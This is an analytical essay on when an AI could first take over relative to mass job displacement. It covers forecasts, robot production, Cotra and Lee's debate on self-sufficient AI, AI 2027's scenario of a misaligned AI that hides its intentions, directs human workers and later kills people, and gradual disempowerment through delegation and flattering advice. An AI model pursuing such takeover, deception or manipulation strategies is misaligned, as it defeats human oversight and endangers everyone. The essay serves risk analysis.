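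Forethought thinks that the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed. Today's systems seem close to being able to drive large changes, and technology rarely improves in big jumps. Diffusion can also be quick once a product is good enough. About a billion people use chatbots every week, and smartphones went from rare to very common in less than a decade. Some technologies matter even without many users. Everyone benefits from weather forecasts that depend on satellite data, which hardly anyone handles directly.

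These are good reasons to expect the world to look different before superintelligence arrives, but weaker evidence against a takeover window. This is because AI could change how a billion people get their news while displacing 5% of work, and an AI might be able to take over before it is superintelligent.

People might also be able to choose the order. Forethought suggests speeding up useful applications, such as tools for forecasting and coordination, so that they arrive before the most dangerous systems. This approach would aim to change what the world is like at date X without changing the date itself.

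### Epoch AI: ordinary jobs before research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a more specific, mainly economic argument that AI will change ordinary work first. Research and development (R&D) has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on R&D labor. A company with a very capable AI would therefore earn more by selling it for everyday work than for R&D.

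Epoch AI also argues that research is hard to automate. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, and judges that abstract reasoning would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. By the time AI could do all 14, it could do most other jobs too. Epoch AI therefore expects waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale, and public opinion to change dramatically, before AI causes explosive growth or very rapid scientific progress.

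That is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, where most of the work happens on a computer. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development suggests that AI research may be among the first kinds of work to be automated, although Epoch AI's claim is about *full* automation. The argument about money is also inconclusive, since a company might use AI for research that earns nothing this year to get a better model next year.

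Epoch AI has a separate answer for AI research, which is that researchers need computers to run experiments as well as ideas. Let *r* be research effort and *c* the computing power available for experiments, and set both to 1 today. If they matter equally, a standard economic formula is

research output = (½*r*^−0.43 + ½*c*^−0.43)^(−1/0.43)

The exponents correspond to an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.7, an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment. If a company gets 100 times as much research effort from AI but no more computers, its research output rises only 3.7-fold. Even infinite effort would raise it just fivefold. On these assumptions, AI can't improve itself without limit in a data center while the rest of the world stays the same. It would need more chips, and to speed up chip production much, AI would have to spread through the chip industry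 and its suppliers.

Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research. Even if self-improvement has a limit, research that went only three or four times faster for a couple of years could bring X forward a long way, while most employers were still running pilot projects.

Epoch AI's argument is therefore about L and early progress toward D, and it doesn't give a date for X. If takeover requires technology that only an explosion of research can produce, Epoch AI's view implies a short window or none. If a less advanced AI could take over, the window might open during the first waves of automation. That window could be long, since Epoch AI advises people to plan for AI to automate jobs gradually, over several years or even decades.

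*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts nearly the reverse. The best engineers will increasingly work on abilities that speed up AI research, so for a year or two publicly available models will be much worse at other tasks than they could be. Automation will seem gradual to AI researchers but more abrupt to teachers and novelists. If that's right, L comes late and D follows quickly. There could still be a window, but it would come from AI research being automated first rather than from slow adoption.

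The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, also focuses on AI research. One of its milestones is an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median guesses in 2026 were that AI made these engineers twice as productive, that the *extra* productivity doubled every five months, and that the milestone required making them 20 times as productive. The extra productivity then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the engineers' output without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A company could reach the milestone years before L, let alone D, so a forecast of automated coding in 2028 is compatible with a forecast that most people will still have jobs in 2040.

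### What the published forecasts measure

Most well-known forecasts of when AI will arrive are about something close to L. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

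The definition is mostly stricter than L. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks. It must also be on sale, so a system that a developer used only internally wouldn't count, however dangerous it was. The definition is looser about cost, because it allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, and few employers would replace anyone at that price.

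The panel may also be underestimating progress. In the same survey, its members forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

Other forecasts of L differ by decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away. He contrasted this with the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century.

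Forecasts about jobs are closer to D. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030, but the share of people working or looking for work to fall only slightly, about as much as an aging population would cause anyway. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which forecasts American employment over the next decade, notes that only 15% of workers used AI every day in May 2026. Neither gives a date for D, and a fall in employment is an imperfect measure of it because people whose work AI takes over may find other work.

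The difference between L and D shows up even in forecasts about a single job. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks from their work, such as rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, but added that these estimates didn't mean they expected to lose their job by early 2029.

| Forecast | What it is about | Result | Closest date |
|---|---|---|---|
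| Davidson's model | AI could automate all cognitive work | Median 2043 | L, but stricter |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI beats most professionals at nearly all office work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | L, but mostly stricter |
| Erdil | AI could do all remote work | About 2045 | L, but stricter |
| AI Futures Project | AI is worth more than all of a company's coders | About 2028 on Kokotajlo's guesses | Earlier than L |
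| Forecasting Research Institute, economy | People working or looking for work | Little change by 2030 | D |
| Davidson's judgment | AI's economic impact when it could first take over | 15% chance of under $3 trillion a year | X compared with D |

None of these gives a date for X. The Forecasting Research Institute's closest question is about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. But takeover-capable AI could exist without attempting a takeover, and a takeover might not kill that many people. People could also cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI.

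It would be more useful to ask forecasters how much paid work AI will be doing when takeover-capable AI first exists. Davidson's 15% is the closest to an answer. Separate forecasts of X and D could be misleading, because whatever speeds up AI tends to bring both dates forward. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, X is 2030 and D is 2033, which leaves a three-year window. If it is slow, X is 2050 and D is 2045, which leaves no window. Someone who saw only the separate forecasts might pair the 2030 X with the 2045 D and conclude that a window could last 15 years.

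## Can an AI take over while it still depends on human workers?

The date when an AI could first take over is hard to forecast, partly because "takeover" can mean different things. An AI might decide what every government and large company does while people go on mining ore, repairing power lines and driving trucks. Or it might kill everyone and then have to do all of that work itself. That would take far more automation, so an AI might become able to rule people many years before it could do without their work.

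*Control of decisions* needs hardly any automation of physical work. Rulers have always depended on other people's labor. If an energy minister started taking orders from an AI overnight, an engineer at a power station would still do the same job the next day. The AI needs access to the people who give orders and to the networks they use.

*Holding out against resistance* is harder. If people find out and try to switch the AI off, it needs some way to keep its computers and electricity running. It can choose where to hold out, though. Suppose it has copies in 30 countries, and each government has a 90% chance of shutting down every copy on its territory. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 30 governments succeed is only about 4%. But a few surviving data centers wouldn't give the AI control of the world, and each would still need technicians, fuel and spare parts.

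*Survival without people* needs the most automation by far.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, and warn against treating an argument for one as an argument for another. They hold that intelligence alone doesn't establish any of them. On their definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. An AI that rules through human workers might not have permanently disempowered people, because the workers could stop working.

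### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. To reach it, AI systems would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Right after the deaths, robots would have to maintain the power grid and the data centers. The AIs could make more copies of themselves for a while by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need new hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations. To keep growing after that, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and cope with the pollution from their industry.

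Whether an AI could survive without human workers depends on how many robots have been deployed as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose that in 2033 an AI can operate a robot well enough to replace an electrical transformer, but utilities own very few robots and still send people to do it. If everyone died, the grid would probably fail before the AI could build the robots it needed. The same AI would be self-sufficient if enough robots were already at work. So an AI that wants to survive a takeover that kills everyone needs enough robots in place as well as the ability to operate them.

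Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. The industry likes new technology, faces little consumer regulation and is already automating its own research. If a supplier is too slow, an AI company can do that part of the work itself.

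Her guess is most plausible for software and chip design, and less plausible for mines and power stations, which need permits and use equipment that lasts for decades. AT&T made its own equipment too and still took about 60 years to convert its network, though it had no capable AI to help.

An AI's ability to cause human extinction is fairly closely tied to its ability to operate without people. The Sociable's summary of a RAND Corporation report on extinction risk lists four things an AI would need to pose a true extinction threat, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. RAND's Michael Vermeer argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out the species would be harder than many people assume. But Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would be in no hurry once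 people had lost control. Extinction could come decades after the takeover.

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs. Many people could also die before AI was self-sufficient. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that killing large numbers of people might help an AI seize or keep power, and that failed takeover attempts might also kill many. An AI could also misjudge how much it depended on people, or not care whether it survived.

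In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra broke the route to self-sufficiency into smaller steps. She asks how much an industry would lose if nobody worked in it:

loss from removing people = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

In every major industry so far, removing the people would have cut output to zero, because tractors and looms stop when their operators leave. AI reaches *adequacy* when machines can first keep some output going without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. A chip industry that normally makes 100 chips an hour has reached adequacy if it could make 2 without people, and supremacy if it could make 105. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only slows a good program down.

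Self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in producing AI, including all the chips, machines and power. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research before self-sufficiency, within a couple of years if it hasn't already. She expects parity in research a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, around 2031. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not by around 2036. Between those dates, there might be AI that is better at research than any team that includes people but would stop running without human maintenance crews.

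She says takeover would be trivial once AI reached supremacy in production, because every country would by then rely on a fully automated military. This argument gives the latest point at which takeover would become possible, but leaves open whether an AI could take over much earlier with people's help.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra debated her forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate was that self-sufficient AI would take 50 years. He gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

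He mostly doubts that there will be enough capable robots soon. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to take even longer, with 10 to 20 years between the first prototype that can do everything a person can and the hundred million or more robots needed to replace human workers.

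One obstacle is that the human hand is hard to match. It has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that weak AI holds robots back more than their hands do, as she thinks it held back self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee agreed that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

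He seems to be on firmer ground about repair. If factories make robots at a constant rate, then

robots in service = robots made per year × average working life in years

Building ten million robots a year would keep 100 million in service if each lasted ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would help, but someone would have to do them. Lee expects companies to use specialized machines for 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot fixed to the floor. That could be the cheapest arrangement for a long time, and it would leave AI dependent on people even in factories that looked almost fully automated.

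Lee's other worry is unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

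The thought experiment somewhat understates what AI could do, because an AI that had worked in a chip factory for years would already know the settings. But AI would have to spend those years in the factory first, so widespread use would have to come well before self-sufficiency. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the related problem that chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, and automating each of them may not be very profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of these jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and program at about the same time.

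### How many people would an AI need?

Cotra and Lee also discussed a weaker milestone, in which people still do some physical work but need no expertise, because they wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace these workers, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee wasn't sure of the exact number, but he guessed tens of millions because the work is spread across many places. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

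A rough calculation supports him. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so 4,000 people could cover at most 1,000 sites. The AI's supply chain would include mines, ports, power stations, substations and factories all over the world. If 50,000 sites each needed one person at all times, the AI would need at least 200,000 people. Cotra's lower number would be enough only if robots could handle nearly every site alone or the supply chain were much simpler.

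The number of workers an AI needs determines what kind of takeover would be enough. If it had to pay each worker $100,000 a year, 3,000 workers would cost $300 million a year, which a criminal organization could raise. Thirty million would cost $3 trillion, or about 3% of world output, and no conspiracy could hire that many people secretly. An AI that controlled governments wouldn't have to, because most of the workers would already have jobs in power stations and mines and could keep them.

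Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes over time. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could sustain itself with a small group of people who had joined it willingly or under threat.

### How soon could there be enough robots?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, output would reach 10 million a year in under five years, or in a little over nine if it doubled once a year. But they don't trust the trend, because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

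Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least 6–9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's current supply, if all of it went to humanoids, would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think that producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would clearly be achievable and 5–10 million plausible.

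If output grew at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 7.5 million a year over those three years, factories would make about 6 million humanoids. If each worked 20 hours a day and was as good as a person, they would do the work of about 21 million people. That is close to the tens of millions Cotra has in mind, but it assumes that the robots hardly ever break, that all of them work in the AI supply chain and that the leap in ability comes very soon. Denain and Rivière expect building factories to take up much of the first year, which would make the total smaller.

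Their estimates also assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. Superintelligent managers might speed up the expansion, but they would still begin with human builders. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

### Would a takeover that came too early destroy its own supplies?

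An AI that took over before it was self-sufficient could lose the human labor that keeps it running. If it killed or scattered enough workers, power grids would fail within days or weeks. Its robots would wear out, and nobody would make parts for them. Supply chains could break down even if most people survived, because a modern factory can stop for lack of a single component.

An AI's dependence on human workers is a strong argument against an early takeover that kills most people, but a much weaker one against a takeover that leaves them at work. An AI that seized power through officials and generals might cause no more disruption than an ordinary coup, during which power stations generally keep running.

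An AI might also survive industrial collapse if it could run on a single computer chip powered by a solar panel and had two robots that could build others from scrap. Hundreds of millions of abandoned chips would be available, and solar panels can last for about 30 years. If the number of robots doubled every six months, two would become a million in less than ten years. The AI could then spend decades rebuilding a chip industry, perhaps with slower machines that are easier to make. But today's best models need far more than one chip, and no robot can build another from scrap, so this would require large advances in both AI efficiency and robotics.

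#### People could do the work

More obviously, the AI could get people to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Tom Davidson's research group, Forethought, calls the transition to a machine-run physical economy an "industrial explosion". *The industrial explosion* divides it into three stages: AI directs human workers, robots build more robots, and eventually very small machines build almost anything. Having AI direct human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This stage probably comes first, according to *The industrial explosion*, because it requires only cognitive advances.

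Kokotajlo describes how an AI might use human workers to build robots in Rodriguez (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. A company with superintelligent AI buys car factories and converts them to make robots. It hires millions of people, many with no experience in construction, and the AI watches through their phones and tells them where each part goes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects people to build the first general-purpose robots, perhaps under AI managers, which would make the start fairly gradual.

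Paid workers have little reason to object, and most don't need to know who is really in charge. Force is less dependable, because threatened workers can sabotage machines or do the job badly, and an AI without many robots needs other people to carry out its threats. So the AI would have a strong reason to make its rule look normal.

#### AI 2027: robots first, killing later

*AI 2027* describes this strategy in detail in the darker of its two endings. A misaligned AI called Agent-5 gains the trust of its developer and the American government. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits while lobbying and giving excellent advice.

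| Time | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Wins over its developer and senior officials | Almost all physical work |
| 2028 | Plans and manages new industrial zones | Build factories under its instructions |
| 2029 | Merges with its Chinese rival under a sham treaty | A few niche jobs, and many jobs in name only |
| 2030 | Kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

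December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. By then the company has been using the AI internally for only about a month, so people lose control fast enough for this to count as a sudden takeover, although the AI does not visibly seize power. It kills people two and a half years later, after robots have made human workers unnecessary.

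Robot production grows very fast in *AI 2027*. By the end of 2028, the industrial zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière think 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible two years later. The comparison is loose because *AI 2027* counts all kinds of robots and has a superintelligence in charge. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to expand industry about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. If industry expands more slowly than he expects, the AI would depend on people for longer, but it could still control them.

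The weaker part of the story is that people keep cooperating for two years without seriously trying to regain control. *AI 2027* makes this believable by having the AI deliver high salaries, new medicines and generous welfare payments. But a single convincing leak in early 2028 could push the government to try to regain control, and it might succeed while human technicians still worked in every data center.

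An AI's physical dependence on people would shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about machine industry in space. Robots don't need air or mild temperatures, and an outpost could start with supplies from Earth and then make more and more of its own parts. On Earth, too, each automated mine or power station would leave one fewer place where people could stop work.

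#### New technology might replace the robots

AI might also skip most of this by inventing small machines or engineered organisms that copy themselves from common materials. Cotra finds it hard to rule out that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories until they produced something like this. Lee thought a smart enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but that a new kind of technology might take decades to develop. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect atomically precise manufacturing to come after self-replicating robots, too late to rescue an AI that took over without those robots.

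Even the quick version would start with laboratory staff, though perhaps only hundreds of them, and they might not realize what they were making. If such a technology is possible and an AI could develop it in months, the AI could become self-sufficient with almost no earlier automation. I wouldn't put much weight on this without evidence that the experiments could go that fast.

### Which takeovers fit inside a window?

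A takeover in which people keep working fits this gap most easily, because it doesn't have to wait for robots. Cotra and Lee both expect a period in which an AI could direct human labor but not replace it. If Lee is right about robots, that period could last for decades. His forecast is therefore much less reassuring about AI control than about extinction.

An AI that had to hold out against open resistance would need either a loyal workforce or extensive automation at power stations and data centers. This kind of takeover might become possible only late in the window, or after it. Success would depend on how many sites the AI had to defend and how quickly people acted.

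A takeover that kills everyone requires AI to be self-sufficient, but AI could reach that point before it has displaced most workers. If it replaced only thirty million people, less than 1% of the world's workforce, it could survive without us while almost everyone still had a job. Robots able to do those jobs could also do many others, so this scenario depends on the AI industry adopting them much sooner than everyone else.

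Suppose the necessary AI and robots exist in 2034. Suppose also that the AI industry takes two years to put them to use, as Cotra would expect, and the rest of the economy takes eight years to automate half its work. AI would then be self-sufficient in 2036, six years before it had displaced most work. If the AI supply chain turned out to depend on most of the wider economy, as Collier's question suggests it might, that gap would shrink or disappear.

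A takeover during this window might hardly show up in employment figures. An AI that still needed miners, electricians and truck drivers would have reason to keep them working, and it might even slow automation if layoffs threatened to cause unrest.

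## Can people lose control gradually while most of them still have jobs?

Gradual disempowerment might not show up in employment figures either. People shape the world partly by making decisions, giving advice, keeping each other company and enforcing the law, and AI could do a lot of that while most people still had jobs. The usual argument, by contrast, assumes that people lose their influence when they lose their jobs.

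Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. All three also need human work and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. The paper puts more weight on this dependence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

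A company or government can stop depending on people's judgment long before it stops depending on their labor. People could therefore lose control gradually without mass displacement, even though a country that needs most of its people to work can't ignore them completely.

### Managers could keep their jobs and stop deciding

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor. People mostly make things for other people, who can afford to buy those things because they have jobs too. If AI did the work, workers would have less money to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. This part of the argument depends on AI displacing workers on a large scale.

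People can hand over decisions to AI without losing their jobs. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 100 are managers who set prices, choose suppliers and decide whom to hire. If those managers come to approve whatever an AI recommends, the AI runs the company, even though all 10,000 people still have jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies this way. They argue that AI will eventually make such decisions faster and better, and that a company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind. The delays that hold back other uses of AI might hardly matter here. A manager who signs without reading saves time, and the company still has someone to blame if things go wrong.

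People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to make worthless. If few students train as accountants because they think AI will do the work in ten years, today's accountants might keep their jobs, but fewer people would later be able to tell whether an AI's accounts were honest. Good pay wouldn't be much reassurance, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do everything.

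Still, managers who have stopped deciding can start again, at least for a few years, and their employees could carry out the new instructions.

### Advice and companionship

Friendship and parental advice aren't paid work, so an AI that replaced them would displace no labor. People can use AI for either without an employer reorganizing anything, and a huge number of people already use chatbots. Attachment can also form quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with home robots that couldn't speak.

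Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI's effect on culture. In the past, an idea could spread only through people, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write about an idea, recommend it and learn from it, it can spread even if it harms its human followers. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and its spread fell far short of AI steering a culture, but it didn't require anyone to lose their job.

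Some evidence about AI advice comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand a moral judgment over to Claude, or let Claude make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

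Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

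In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, partly because the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over that period. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training an AI to win users' approval might make the problem worse.

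These results provide very little evidence about who controls society. The study covered single conversations with one company's product. If severe risks of false beliefs occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about an even chance of at least one conversation with such a risk, but a small group of vulnerable users may account for most of them. All conversations also counted equally, so a teenager's question about a breakup had the same weight as a minister's question about a war. Thousands of people could fall into delusions without affecting who governs. A country could also lose control of its policies through advice that every official found accurate and helpful, if all the advice came from the same few models.

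The paper's best argument connecting chatbot use to society is about work. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win most of the business, and their work reflects the AI's judgment more than the person's, the economy could drift away from what people want even though every team still includes a person.

### Police, soldiers and politicians

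Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve in the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI with oil states, which can give less attention to their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. While most people live on wages, a government without oil can't easily do without their taxes, so this dependence should last until around the displacement date.

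In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi doubts that taxes matter so much. He thinks ordinary people's limited influence comes mostly from what they could do if a government pushed them too far, including rebelling and refusing to work.

Rebellion could become hopeless before most people lose their jobs, because few people work in security. If soldiers and police officers make up 2% of the workforce, a government could replace all of them while the other 98% of workers kept their jobs. It would no longer have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd. Replacing them completely would take very capable robots, so it would probably happen late. But surveillance needs only cameras, phones and software, and AI might let a government predict protests and stop them before they began.

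Politicians could hand over their judgment to AI without any new equipment. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians may gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks voters might be pleased at first, because politicians with good AI advice would represent them better. A parliament has only a few hundred members, so this shift could happen within a few years.

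| What AI takes over | Could it spread before mass job loss? | What might slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | No, by definition | Reorganization, robots, regulation |
| Decisions | Yes, because few people make the important ones | Liability, managers who want to stay in charge |
| Advice | Yes, and it has already begun | Distrust after bad advice |
| Companionship | Yes, because most of it is unpaid | A preference for human company |
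| Policing | Surveillance could, but robot police probably not | Courts, robots, public anger |

### Would one loss lead to others?

Voters and governments might notice the economy drifting out of human control and correct it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a correction in one place can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living and have less to bargain with. If it regulates what AI may say to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state helps only if AI hasn't already shaped their opinions. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

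In his notes on the paper, Davidson wondered why the links between the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep things good, given that things are reasonably good now. Citizens with money and sound information can elect a government that protects both. The objection is fair, because the links can spread improvements as well as damage. One of the paper's coauthors answered that it could easily go the other way, and was most worried that people would come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible, a belief they could form while they still had jobs.

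### Could people without jobs keep control?

If unemployed people could keep control, gradual disempowerment might come long after mass job loss, or never. Davidson objects that people who own capital would still have an income and could have AI invest for them. He adds that if AI earned its own wages, competition between AI systems might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax whatever was left.

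Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a fair share of an economy that is changing so fast. Suppose people start with half of all income, and their income grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After ten years they are 63% richer, but their share has fallen from 50% to about 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, as opposed to *absolute disempowerment*, where people struggle to afford basics such as food and energy. If people had owned a representative slice of everything, their share wouldn't have fallen. But at the time of this exchange, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

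Property also depends on a state that protects it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. A coauthor replied that workers who lose their savings can earn more, while people who live on their savings might starve if they lost them.

Votes may be harder to keep than property. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to have much more time for protest. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, a government might decide it had to restrict their freedom, and it would no longer need them to move around freely to get to work.

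Kulveit offered the British monarchy as an example of formal power that no longer means much. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power slowly and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown for defying Parliament. That seems right, and it makes the monarchy a better precedent for a violent takeover, or the threat of one, than for gradual disempowerment.

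### Does the AI have to be misaligned?

Davidson's main objection is that the paper's most convincing paths either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. If AI is aligned, presidents and the heads of AI companies can ask it where things are heading and get an honest answer, and there are few enough of them to agree on a way out. He guesses that scenarios in which *everyone* loses control of aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

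He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would have millions of AIs researching the problem. Those AIs would either solve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the research, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. A gradual problem also gives people time to respond. He thinks it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

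Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks his argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials only approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, he argues, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of control and change the AI's goals.

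Davidson has the stronger argument about the most powerful people, but his case is weaker for everyone else. Ordinary citizens could also ask an honest AI what was coming, but they might not be able to do anything about it. Most people could therefore lose nearly all their influence to a small elite with perfectly aligned AI, without anyone planning it.

Even the elite might lose control. Davidson made the best case he could for this view, which opposes his own, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering AI that tells uncomfortable truths, and leaders come to believe what their own products tell them.

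### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as onlookers. These scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow things down. Workers have resisted automation before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than weavers were.

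He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost out because of it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union may be better at cushioning job losses, for example, and China has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. He also thinks the *expectation* of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. He calls this a "social singularity".

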